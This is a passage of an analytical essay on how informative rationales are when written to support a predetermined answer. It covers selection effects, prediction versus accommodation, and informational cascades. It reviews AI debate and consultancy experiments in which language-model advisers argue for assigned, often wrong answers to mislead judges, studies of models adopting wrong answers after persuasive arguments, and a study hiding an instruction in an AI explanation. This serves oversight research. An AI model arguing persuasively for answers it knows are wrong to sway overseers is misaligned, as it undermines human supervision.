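The rule also applies to the boxes. Suppose a box can carry three independent signs. Like the blue stamp, each appears on 60% of boxes with a diamond and 20% of empty ones. The bidder starts at even odds and cannot see box B. An arguer told to defend box B names every favorable sign on the box and then says "therefore, box B". The next table compares a bidder who counts only the stated signs with one who also accounts for the arguer's selection.

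| Signs named so far | Counting only the stated signs | Allowing for selection, while the arguer may go on | Allowing for selection, after the arguer stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 11% |
| 1 | 75% | 66% | 43% |
| 2 | 90% | 86% | 82% |
| 3 | 96% | 96% | 96% |

If the arguer gives only one favorable sign before "therefore," that counts against the box, because it means that the other two signs were missing. In a comment under the essay, Yudkowsky wrote that the listener's estimate rises with each point and then drops sharply when the arguer stops, since stopping rules out further points. He also agreed with another commenter that a weak opening should already lower the estimate, because people usually start with their best points.

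In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed how much buyers can infer from a seller's silence. Suppose four sellers have boxes worth $90, $60, $30 and $10, and each holds an unforgeable certificate of the box's value. If all four stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, $47.50, for any box. The sellers of the $90 and $60 boxes do better by showing their certificates. Buyers then expect a silent seller's box to be worth $20, the average of the remaining two, so the $30 seller shows a certificate too. Only the $10 seller gains nothing by showing one, and buyers who understand this pay a silent seller $10.

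The argument holds only if buyers know that every seller has a certificate, and if certificates are free to show and impossible to fake. Readers of ordinary rationales seldom know what the writer could have said, and a writer with nothing verifiable to offer can fill the page with unverifiable claims. If some sellers never had a certificate, buyers should think less badly of silence, because it may be innocent. The copywriter is an extreme case, since someone who has never seen the boxes has no facts to withhold.

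An opposing arguer can supply what the reader does not know. If the bidder has no idea how many signs a box might carry, he learns little from the first arguer's "therefore", but a second arguer, working for the owner of box A, has good reason to point out that two signs are missing. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* gives this as the theory behind courts, where someone has a motive to present each piece of evidence. With two boxes, two opposed arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer. Many real questions have more than two possible answers, and in a contest between two camps, no one may be arguing for the true one.

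The essay also warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore unwelcome facts. Someone who has followed a dispute for years probably already knows the best points on their own side. When an opponent brings up the blue stamp, they have no reason to assume that undiscovered favorable signs would offset it. Discounting evidence for selection makes sense mainly for people hearing one side of a question for the first time.

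### Experiments with an assigned side

Researchers who study how people could supervise more capable AI systems have compared using one adviser with using two. In *consultancy*, a single adviser argues for an answer, and a judge questions the adviser and then decides. In *debate*, two advisers argue for opposite answers in front of the judge. Experimenters usually assign the single adviser the correct answer half the time and a wrong one the other half, so the assignment gives the judge no information about which answer is correct. If judges become more accurate, the improvement must come from the adviser's arguments.

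In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges comprehension questions about science-fiction stories the judges could not read. The advisers were language models that could read the stories. They could quote from the text, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched. People answered 60% of the questions correctly with no help, 78% with one adviser, and 88% with two opposed advisers.

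A gain of 18 points from an adviser who is wrong half the time is large, and it shows that an argument for an assigned answer can carry a good deal of information. But unlike the copywriter, these advisers had the whole story in front of them, and the judges could rely on the quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that, without verified quotations, an adviser on the wrong side could invent a different story.

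The remaining mistakes seem to come from the adviser's selection of evidence. When a single adviser defending the wrong answer misled a human judge, it was most often because the judge had failed to draw out the key quotations. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a similar problem in an earlier experiment with human judges, where many errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

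Khan and colleagues also made the advisers more persuasive, for example by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. With a single adviser, a language model judge became less accurate as the adviser grew more persuasive, because the selection helped wrong answers more than right ones. In debates, the judge became more accurate as the advisers grew more persuasive. Advisers were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for stronger advisers.

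*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with language models as judges. Debate beat a single randomly assigned adviser throughout. Compared with having no adviser, debate helped all but the weakest judge when the advisers had an article that the judge could not see. When everyone had the same material, the results were mixed, and on the image questions judges with a single adviser did worse than judges who answered alone. Correct answers were again easier to defend, but this advantage was not consistently larger with stronger advisers.

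In practice an adviser usually defends the answer it would give if asked directly, so Kenton and colleagues also looked separately at the cases where the assigned answer matched that one. The advisers were right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type, but the judges found them equally convincing whether they were right or wrong. An argument that convinces equally often either way has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so the judge's agreement added almost nothing to what the adviser's choice of answer already showed.

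The judges caught fewer errors here than when the experimenters had assigned the wrong answer at random. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the questions an adviser gets wrong are harder than average, which would make the flaws in its arguments harder to spot. If so, experiments that assign answers at random may overstate how well a reader can catch an adviser's honest mistakes.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) published the newest follow-up, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 questions about ten scientific and technical developments unfamiliar to most people, such as supersonic aircraft policy and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The adviser was Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, and it had no hidden text to quote from. Judges answered before and after the exchange. Across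 five experiments, 507 people took part. The table compares their results with the earlier ones. For Khan and colleagues, the first number in each pair is the accuracy of judges with no adviser.

| Judges | One assigned adviser | Two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|
| People, Khan and colleagues | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Language models, Khan and colleagues | 48% → 54% | 48% → 76% |
| People, Carro and colleagues | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |
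| Claude Sonnet 4, Carro and colleagues | 84% → 77% | 85% → 79% |

Without a text to quote, the single adviser gave people nothing they could use. The debate result is better, but those judges began at 41%, below chance, and would have risen to 50% by tossing a coin. We can credit the debate with the full 16-point rise only if none of it came from random guessing. The final 58% is 8 points above chance, a more modest result than the rise suggests.

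Language models gave mixed results as judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after reading debates, and several other commercial models hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4 lost about eight points after hearing a single adviser, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48% after debates. Information cannot make a careful reader less accurate on average, so these losses must come from judges giving the arguments too much weight.

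The two human studies differ in their questions, judges and advisers, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of verified quotations, but the contrast fits the rest of the evidence. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding by Elasky and colleagues that, when the judge sees everything the debaters see, debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Arguments for an assigned side seem to help when the writer knows something the reader doesn't and the reader can confirm it.

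### Reasons a reader can check

Mathematicians often decide what they want to prove and then look for a proof, sometimes working backwards from the theorem. This doesn't make the result less trustworthy, because a false theorem has no valid proof. Once a reader has checked the steps, the likelihood ratio is infinite, compared with 1.19 for the clever arguer's page.

Yet the proof adds no information by the standard measure, because the theorem already follows from the axioms. Finzi and colleagues list this, along with AlphaZero, as a case where standard information theory conflicts with common sense.

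Xu and colleagues resolve the clash by measuring information for a particular kind of reader. They define V as the set of all methods that reader can use to turn a message into probabilities. The reader's uncertainty about the truth is the lowest average penalty that any method in V can achieve, using the same logarithmic penalty as the earlier forecasting game. *Usable information* is how much a message lowers that penalty. If V contains every possible method, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

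For a rationale, the relevant quantity is what it adds for a reader who already has the answer. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes this conditional version, which we can write as

I_V(R → T | A) = H_V(T | A) − H_V(T | A, R)

where H_V is the lowest penalty that a reader limited to V can reach.

Suppose a friend looks at many numbers about the size of 8,051, says that each one is not prime, and is right three times in four. The listener can multiply two numbers but has no time to search for factors. Given only the friend's word, the listener is 75% sure that a number is not prime, which leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty. Now suppose the friend starts from the claim "not prime", searches for factors to support it, and supplies them whenever they exist. For 8,051, the listener multiplies 83 by 97 and is certain that it is not prime. When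 the friend supplies no factors, the listener can be certain that the number is prime. The rationale, or its absence, removes all 0.811 bits of this listener's uncertainty, but it would add nothing for an ideal reader, who could factor the numbers instantly.

Xu and colleagues use a more extreme example from encryption, in which an army intercepts coded messages about its opponent's plans. An observer with unlimited computing power could decode them, so the messages already contain the plans in the standard sense. But they are noise to a human analyst until someone decodes them. Decoding creates usable information without further contact with the opponent.

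How much a rationale tells a reader depends on the reader as well as the text. A child who cannot multiply can't check the factors of 8,051, and should treat the friend's explanation much as the bidder treats the copywriter's paragraph. Readers can check most rationales only in part. They may be able to verify a quotation but not a medical claim, or follow nine steps of an argument and take the tenth on trust. They can then accept false answers, and their odds are again something like the clever arguer's 95% and 80%.

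Xu and colleagues' definition also requires that the reader always be able to ignore a message, which guarantees that usable information is never negative. Real readers may fail to meet this condition. Claude Sonnet 4 lost eight points after hearing an adviser, and would have done better to keep its first answer. Usable information therefore measures what a reader could extract with the best method within its abilities, and an actual reader may extract less or end up worse off.

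### Whether the origin of a reason matters

The *genetic fallacy* is judging a claim by where it came from instead of on its merits. Discounting a rationale because its writer started from the answer may seem to be an example.

The charge is fair for anything the reader has checked, such as the factors of 8,051. When the reader takes a claim on trust, the words are evidence only because of how they were produced. A thermometer reading is informative because temperature moves the mercury, so a reading somebody painted on the glass is uninformative even if it shows the same number. A reader can also discount a rationale without rejecting its conclusion. The bidder who ignores the copywriter's paragraph, for example, still gives box B a 75% chance.

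Philosophers of science have argued for centuries over whether a theory gains more support from predicting new results than from being built to *accommodate* known ones. In *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, Maher (1988) uses the term *predictivist thesis* for the view that known results support a theory less strongly than later discoveries would. A theory built to accommodate known results resembles a rationale written from the answer, because both are made to fit their target.

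The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes sharp disagreement about whether prediction has special value. John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions impress only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that it seems real because someone who proposes a theory before seeing the data usually has another reason for it, and that reason supports the theory, so a lucky guess gains no support from being made before the data were seen.

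Maher's best-known argument on the other side involves 100 tosses of a coin. One person watches 99 tosses, recites the results, and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results in advance and gets the first 99 right. Both lists match the first 99 tosses and end with heads. But the first person only had to repeat what they saw, while the second almost certainly has a reliable method, because the chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is one in 2⁹⁹.

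In Marc Lange's version of the example, the 99 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails, and both people say that the next will be tails. It then makes little difference who predicted the tosses and who watched them, because the listener can see the reason for the prediction in the list itself. In the original version, the listener has to rely on the speaker's method and so needs to know how the speaker produced the list. Likewise, the origin of a rationale matters less the better the reader can judge its content.

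Another part of the dispute shows that building something to fit is not always a defect. Ronald Giere argued that a theory gains no support from facts used to construct it, because it was certain to fit them no matter what. Deborah Mayo replied that "no matter what" can mean either "whatever the facts are" or "whether or not the theory is true." Suppose a teacher calculates and announces a class's average test score. The announced average will fit the scores whatever they are, but it could hardly fit them if it were false. The copywriter's paragraph, by contrast, fits the answer "box B" whether or not the diamond is there.

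By Mayo's distinction, the right question about a rationale is whether it would have turned out just as well if the answer were false. Whether the writer found the answer or the reasons first is only a clue to that. The friend who searched for the factors of 8,051 began with the conclusion that it was composite, but could not have found factors if it were prime.

Readers can sometimes tell from a strained rationale that it was made to fit the answer. Chemists once held that burning substances release a material called phlogiston. When they learned that some substances gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. This fitted the observation but conflicted with other beliefs about matter. Peter Lipton builds on such cases in his defense of prediction. He argues that people who have to accommodate an awkward fact are tempted to fudge and judge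 their own fudging poorly, so knowing that a theory was under this pressure is a useful warning.

Most of the accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy are of this kind. They treat a theory's history as a sign of some other quality, such as a reliable method or a coherent set of assumptions, and the history no longer matters if one can examine that quality directly. Jarrett Leplin objects to anything stronger, arguing that a theorist's hopes and intentions have no bearing on whether the theory is well supported. Roger White defends a stronger version. He argues that even fully informed scientists cannot see exactly how reliable their own methods of judgment are, so they can still learn something from a record of successful prediction.

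The weaker version is enough to answer the charge of genetic fallacy, and it allows a rationale's origin to matter even after a reader has checked a great deal. A judge in the experiments of Khan and colleagues could confirm that every quotation appeared in the story. The judge still needed to know that the adviser was defending an assigned side, because confirming the quotations did not reveal which passages the adviser had left out.

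## How people and language models respond to these rationales

An ideal bidder reads the copywriter's paragraph and stays at 75%. It is hard to measure whether ordinary readers do the same, because a reader who becomes more confident after an explanation may have found something in it that favors the answer. An experimenter can check for this by attaching the same kind of explanation to both right and wrong answers.

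If readers accept 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, their acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 60/50, or 1.2. An explanation that helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones raises this ratio, while one that only persuades raises both percentages and lowers the ratio toward 1, which it reaches if readers accept everything.

### Exam answers that readers could not check

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) ran such an experiment in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, with five groups of 25 high-school graduates. Each participant saw eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Most participants could not solve problems this hard, but they knew enough to follow an explanation. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a language model that reasons at length in writing before it answers.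 Each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones, judged whether each was correct, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

One group saw only the problem and R1's answer. A second group also saw a one-sided explanation from another model, DeepSeek V3, which had been given the problem and R1's answer and told to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong. The other groups saw R1's full reasoning, a short summary of it, or a two-sided explanation in which V3 gave reasons the answer might be right and reasons it might be wrong. Everyone who saw more than the problem and answer also said whether the extra material had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer.

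| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Ratio | Found it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 | – |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 | 83.0% |
| Summary of R1's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 | 64.0% |
| R1's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 | 56.5% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues call R1's reasoning and the one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they lead people to accept more answers, whether right or wrong. But the one-sided explanation raised acceptance by 14 points for right answers and only 4 for wrong ones. If it had persuaded a fifth of the people who would otherwise have rejected the answer, regardless of whether the answer was right, people would have accepted about 68% of right answers and 64% of wrong ones, and the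 ratio of the two rates would have fallen from 1.11 to 1.08. The ratio rose to 1.28, so at face value the explanations were slightly informative.

The experiment is too small to show whether the explanations helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones, because each percentage rests on only about 100 judgments. Participants accepted right answers 6 points more often than wrong ones when they saw the answer alone, and 16 points more often when they also saw the one-sided explanation. That 10-point improvement has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 10 points, so the explanations may have helped a good deal or not at all. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each person's eight judgments are not independent. It is also uncertain whether the explanations made participants more likely to accept answers overall, since acceptance rose from 57% to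 66%, a little under two standard errors.

Palod and colleagues also write that one-sided explanations significantly increased "false trust" compared with the answer alone. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. By that definition, it was highest with the answer alone, at 47.3%, and 43.9% with the one-sided explanation. They tested each condition against the two-sided explanation and report no direct test of the one-sided explanation against the answer alone. In a regression, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with the one-sided explanation as with the two-sided one (95% interval 1.11 to 2.70). A simpler comparison of the same two groups could not rule out a difference of zero.

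V3 also had far more information than the copywriter, because it was given the problem and could work on it. For one right answer, the value of an integral, V3 wrote a complete derivation that a reader who remembers some calculus can follow line by line. A wrong value has no valid derivation, so V3's explanation of one must contain an error, which a participant might notice.

The results for different levels of knowledge fit this account. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it given time, or could not solve the problem. On problems they thought they might solve, participants who saw the one-sided explanation judged 61% of answers correctly, compared with 47% for those who saw the answer alone. On problems they said they could not solve, the figures were 51% and 47%, and more than half of the answers they accepted after a one-sided explanation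 were wrong. These subgroups are smaller still, so the pattern only weakly suggests that the explanations mainly helped readers who could partly check them.

Participants said that V3's one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83% of cases, against 56.5% for R1's own reasoning. But V3 had not produced the answer and had no access to R1's reasoning. R1 wrote its reasoning before its answer, and on problems this hard the answer probably depended on much of that reasoning. Participants accepted answers at similar rates with either one.

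When participants found R1's reasoning helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 56% of their judgments were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time, and 67% of their judgments were correct. Palod and colleagues take this as a sign that people get worse at spotting errors as explanations become more convincing. But participants rated the reasoning after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

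With the two-sided explanation, people accepted 57.3% of answers overall, the same share as with the answer alone, but more of those answers were right. The gap between right and wrong acceptances grew by about 15 points, or one and a half standard errors, so a larger study could easily change the ranking. In the integral example, where the answer is right, V3's case against it consists mostly of mistakes that someone might have made, such as forgetting a factor of one half. If V3 cited actual mistakes when an answer was wrong but only hypothetical ones when it was right, readers could use that difference to judge the answer, which is a plausible reason for the advantage.

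### Everyday questions argued both ways

People reading an explanation of an exam problem have little knowledge of their own to check it against. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) instead used questions that most people can answer from common sense, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The researchers took 100 questions from two standard collections, with the correct answer and one wrong answer for each. The language model GPT-4o wrote a case for and against every answer. People then read the case for an answer, the case against it, or both, and rated the answer's plausibility from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Seventeen language models did the same task.

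GPT-4o argued for and against every answer, so the side it took didn't indicate which answer was correct. It also reported no new facts about the situation. For example, it argued for "bedroom" by saying that bedrooms are private and quiet, and against it by saying that many people share theirs. The table averages the results for the two collections of questions. The last three columns show the average rating of correct answers minus that of wrong ones.

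| Shown with the answer | People: correct answers | People: wrong answers | Gap, people | Gap, OpenAI models | Gap, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 | 1.90 | 1.16 |
| Case for | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.66 |
| Case against | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.09 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| Both cases | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.21 | 1.12 | 0.56 |

A case for a wrong answer raised people's ratings of it by almost half a point. A case against a correct answer had the largest effect, lowering its rating by more than a point. But people also rated correct answers about a third of a point lower after reading a case for them. Palta and colleagues suggest that people become suspicious when someone argues for the obvious, since speakers don't normally do that. The ratings without any rationale came from an earlier study, though, so a difference between the two sets of raters may explain part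 of the drop. The models instead rated both kinds of answer higher after a favorable case, by about 0.9 points for wrong answers and 0.3 for correct ones.

The rationales brought the ratings of correct and wrong answers closer together, whether they argued for or against an answer. This would be expected if readers gave weight to arguments that were equally available for every answer. For rationales that argued for an answer, part of the narrowing may come from the scale, because an answer already rated near 5 has little room to rise. Readers can also learn from such a rationale, for example by noticing a possibility they had overlooked, but if that had been the main effect, the ratings should usually have moved further apart.

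Seeing both cases helped the participants in the exam study but not these readers. One difference is that these readers mostly knew the answer already, so the two cases gave them little except reasons to doubt it. There is some sign of the same effect in the exam study. On the few problems that participants said they could solve at once, they judged 80% of answers correctly when shown the answer alone, but 61.5% when shown the two-sided explanation.

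### Language models and rationales for wrong answers

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, tested what in a rationale makes a language model change its answer. They gave GPT-4o a multiple-choice question and the correct answer, which they presented as the model's own earlier answer. They then showed it a message from another agent supporting a wrong answer and asked it to answer again.

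The message took one of four forms. It stated only the wrong answer, asserted that this answer was correct, added generic text that resembled reasoning but did not address the problem, or gave a plausible argument for the wrong answer that was specific to the question. GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, wrote these arguments. Two Chinese models then received the same 500 cases and messages. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

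| Message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Assertion that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Argument specific to the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

For GPT-4o, most of the effect came from the bare answer. In a similar run where it reconsidered without a message, it picked the same wrong answer only 8.2% of the time. Asserting that the answer was correct made no detectable difference. Generic text added 13 points, and the specific argument added another 9.

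Of the other two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted the wrong answer 12 points less often after generic text than after a plain assertion, and Qwen3-Plus showed no clear difference. With different messages and new calls, generic text raised GPT-4o's adoption rate by only 2 points over the bare answer. In every version of the experiment, all three models adopted the wrong answer more often after specific arguments than after generic text.

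These percentages do not measure how often models give in to wrong answers in ordinary use, because the 500 cases came from 100 questions on which GPT-4o had shown signs of dropping a right answer after reading others' reasoning. This selection raises GPT-4o's adoption rates and makes the comparison with the other two models unfair. In nearly half the cases, the "earlier answer" was not the one GPT-4o had given. The generic text was also about 130 tokens longer than the assertion, and the specific argument was about 100 tokens longer than the generic text, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of better content from that of more words.

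Another limit is that every message supported a wrong answer. If a model also adopts right answers more often after specific arguments, it may be responding sensibly to arguments that are usually better when the answer is true. In another part of the study, Hao and colleagues had five copies of GPT-4o answer the same questions and then read one another's answers, with or without the reasoning. In 487 cases, a copy kept its answer when it reconsidered alone and when it saw only the others' answers, but switched to one of theirs when it also saw their reasoning. Of these switches, 146 went from wrong to right, 166 from right to wrong, and 175 from one wrong answer to another.

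The reasons in these cases therefore did slightly more harm than good. On the questions where the copies disagreed, reasoning did raise the accuracy of individual copies, from 44.5% with answers alone to 45.9%. But over all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time whether the copies read one another's reasoning or reconsidered alone. Reading the reasoning used 57% more tokens.

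Hao and colleagues identified the copies most likely to switch answers and prompted them to answer more independently. Those copies made fewer harmful switches but also fewer helpful ones, and accuracy did not detectably improve. The system used to pick out these copies could predict fairly well which ones would switch, but not whether the switch would be an improvement.

### Mistaking a defense for a record

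Readers may give a rationale too much weight because they take it for a record, like the appraiser's notes, of how the answerer reached the answer. The helpfulness ratings in the exam study support this explanation. The screen introduced V3's one-sided text with the words "This answer may be correct because", which doesn't suggest that the text records R1's thinking. Participants still rated it the best guide to how the AI had reached its answer.

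*Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024) found that people trusted language models' responses about equally, whatever type of explanation came with them. When people could compare several responses, they trusted those with explanations more, especially post-hoc explanations. They also trusted false explanations less in that setting. Readers may therefore have some ability to judge explanations but not use it when they see only one.

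Palod and colleagues describe two other studies, both from 2025. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimate a model's accuracy when they read its default explanations. In *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, Kim and colleagues found that explanations make people rely more on a model's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on the wrong answers when sources were cited or the explanation contained inconsistencies. Both studies' findings fit the idea that readers treat an explanation as a sign of underlying evidence, which sources and inconsistencies help them test.

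But these findings could also have other causes. A more direct test would be to tell half the readers that the writer had started from the answer. If those readers changed their views as much as the others, a false belief about where the reasons came from could not be the main cause. The exam study did not include such a group.

### Fluency and empty reasons

Readers may also mistake good writing for competence. Palod and colleagues suspect that R1's reasoning persuades people because it sounds like an expert working through a problem. They also suggest that training on human approval teaches models to write explanations that satisfy readers. Their data offer little direct support for either suggestion. Participants found the summaries, which were tidier than R1's full reasoning, more helpful, but accepted slightly fewer answers when shown the summaries than when shown the full reasoning.

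The other experiments do not identify fluency as the cause either. Palta and colleagues found almost no relation between a rationale's length and how far it moved people's or models' ratings. The generic text in Hao and colleagues, a fairly good test of style without relevant content, had no consistent effect across models, but the specific arguments did. A model that responds to specific content is at least responding to the part of a rationale that could be informative, although here that content was misleading.

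The best-known evidence that even an empty reason can persuade people is *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine at a New York university and asked to go first. The experimenter gave some people no reason, some a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), and others the reason "because I have to make copies", which adds nothing to a request to use a copying machine.

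If the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, 60% agreed when given no reason, 93% when given the empty reason and 94% when given the real one. If the experimenter had more pages, 24% agreed when given either no reason or the empty one, and 42% when given the real one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people habitually accept requests that come with reasons, but start paying attention to the reason when agreeing would inconvenience them.

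Popular accounts often leave out the second half of this result. The first half comes from very small groups, since the 93% is 14 people out of 15 and the 60% is 9 out of 15. The statistician Andrew Gelman reanalyzed the figures in a 2024 blog post, *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*. For small favors, the difference is 33 percentage points, with a standard error of 14. For large and small favors combined, 50% agreed after an empty reason and 37.5% after none, a difference of 12.5 points with a standard error of 11. Gelman considers the data too noisy to support strong conclusions either way.

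Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, ran three more studies at copying machines, with 220 people. In the first, people agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they must have paid attention to the reason. The next two studies did not reproduce Langer's result, but Folkes used different wordings, so these were not exact repetitions. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. These studies also measured whether people would let a stranger use a copying machine, not whether they would believe a claim.

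Two later experiments tested empty or unfaithful explanations from computers and had opposing results. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) split 30 people into three groups, who used a nutrition recommender with no explanations, empty ones or real ones. People trusted the recommender about as much with empty explanations as with real ones, though with so few people the study could easily have missed a difference. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked people whether songs had won or lost in the Eurovision Song Contest. Some saw an AI's prediction with a "bogus explanation" that was plausible but did not reflect how the AI worked. They followed the AI less often than people who saw no explanation, and participants generally stuck with their own intuition.

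### Outcomes that seem likelier once explained

A rationale may also change a reader's estimate by making an outcome easier to imagine. In 1977, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and colleagues asked people to read a patient's case history and explain how it might have led to a particular event later in the patient's life. Those who wrote an explanation rated the event as more likely, even if they had known from the start that the event was hypothetical. They had made up the explanation themselves, so they had no reason to think it recorded anyone's evidence.

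Reading an explanation may not have the same effect as writing one. The closest evidence on reading comes from Palta and colleagues, who found that wrong answers seemed more plausible after GPT-4o described circumstances in which they could be true. Correct answers did not gain in the same way, perhaps because readers could already imagine them easily. If the effect comes mainly from imagining the answer, warning readers that the writer started from it may not help, because they would still find the answer easier to picture even knowing that the explanation was no evidence.

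### Readers who barely read

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* that people often take in very little of a rationale, whereas all of these accounts assume that they take in at least some. In the study, 283 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. In one round, the researchers fixed the suggestions in advance, then built each explanation by calculating how well each fact about the student fitted the suggestion.

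Participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases. The researchers had hidden an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the option that the facts did not support. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction. It was easy to miss because it appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with every participant's first choice. Participants were not careless about the task as a whole, and their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestions. Those who made their final choice in under two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those who took more than 20 seconds, though easier cases may have taken less time.

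People who skim an explanation may still treat its presence as a sign that the answer has a basis, but they are unlikely to notice a flaw in it. They also skim more when they already agree with the answer. Spillner and colleagues found that, after allowing for other factors, participants spent about 46% less time on their final choice if the AI's suggestion matched their first one.

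## What happens when many agents repeat one answer with different reasons

A reader who sees an answer and a rationale written from it can mistake them for two pieces of evidence. If ten people or programs report the same answer after hearing one another's conclusions, the reader can mistake it for ten independent findings. Giving each report a different argument makes the ten look even more like separate investigations.

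In 1992, the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed how a group can end up repeating one answer even though every member reasons correctly. They called this pattern an informational cascade in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model the same year and called it herd behavior.

### How a cascade starts

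Suppose ten appraisers inspect the two boxes separately. Each inspection favors the right box 70% of the time, independently of the others. The appraisers then take turns naming a box. Each hears the earlier announcements but doesn't learn what the others saw. An appraiser whose evidence is evenly balanced goes by their own inspection.

Ada speaks first and names box B, which her inspection favored. Ben's inspection also favored B, so he names it too. If his inspection had favored A, it would have canceled Ada's, and he would have named A. Everyone can therefore tell from his announcement that both inspections favored B. Each inspection multiplies the odds for B by 70/30, so the chance that B holds the diamond is now 84.5%.

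Cleo's inspection favored A. That cancels one of the two inspections in favor of B and leaves her 70% sure of B, so she names B. She would have named B whatever she had seen, so nobody learns anything from her announcement. Dan, who speaks next, is in the same position, and so is everyone after him.

| Appraiser | Own inspection favored | Names, after hearing only the earlier announcements | Names, if everyone also says what they saw |
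|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Ada) | B | B | B |
| 2 (Ben) | B | B | B |
| 3 (Cleo) | A | B | B |
| 4 (Dan) | A | B | A |
| 5 | A | B | A |
| 6 | B | B | B |
| 7 | A | B | A |
| 8 | A | B | A |
| 9 | B | B | A |
| 10 | A | B | A |

All ten appraisers name box B when they hear only announcements, although six of the ten inspections favored A. Someone who knew all ten results would put the chance of A at 84.5%.

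Wrong cascades are fairly common. The first two inspections both favor the right box 49% of the time and both favor the wrong box 9% of the time. Otherwise they cancel out, and the next two appraisers start afresh. So 9 of every 58 cascades, or 15.5%, settle on the wrong box, and adding appraisers doesn't lower that figure. If a hundred appraisers pooled what they saw instead, the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

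The original model, by Bikhchandani and colleagues, gives slightly worse results because it assumes that someone with evenly balanced evidence tosses a coin. Ben might then have named B because of the coin, so his agreement with Ada is weaker evidence. Two matching announcements make B only 75% likely, and about a quarter of cascades are wrong.

### Ten rationales for a copied answer

Now suppose that each appraiser from Cleo onward writes a page in favor of box B, working only from the answer. One page discusses the habits of people who own diamonds, another the advantages of plain containers, and no two pages share an argument. A reader who treats the ten reports as independent inspections multiplies the odds by 70/30 ten times and gets about 4,800 to 1, or 99.98%. The correct figure is still 84.5%, so the real chance of a mistake is between one in six and one in seven.

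The earlier proof covers this case. Cleo's announcement and all later ones follow from the first two, and the pages follow from the announcements, so

I(T; A₃, R₃, …, A₁₀, R₁₀ | A₁, A₂) = 0

Here A₃ and R₃ are Cleo's answer and rationale, and the numbering continues in order for the agents after her. Eight more answers, each with its own rationale, add zero bits of information.

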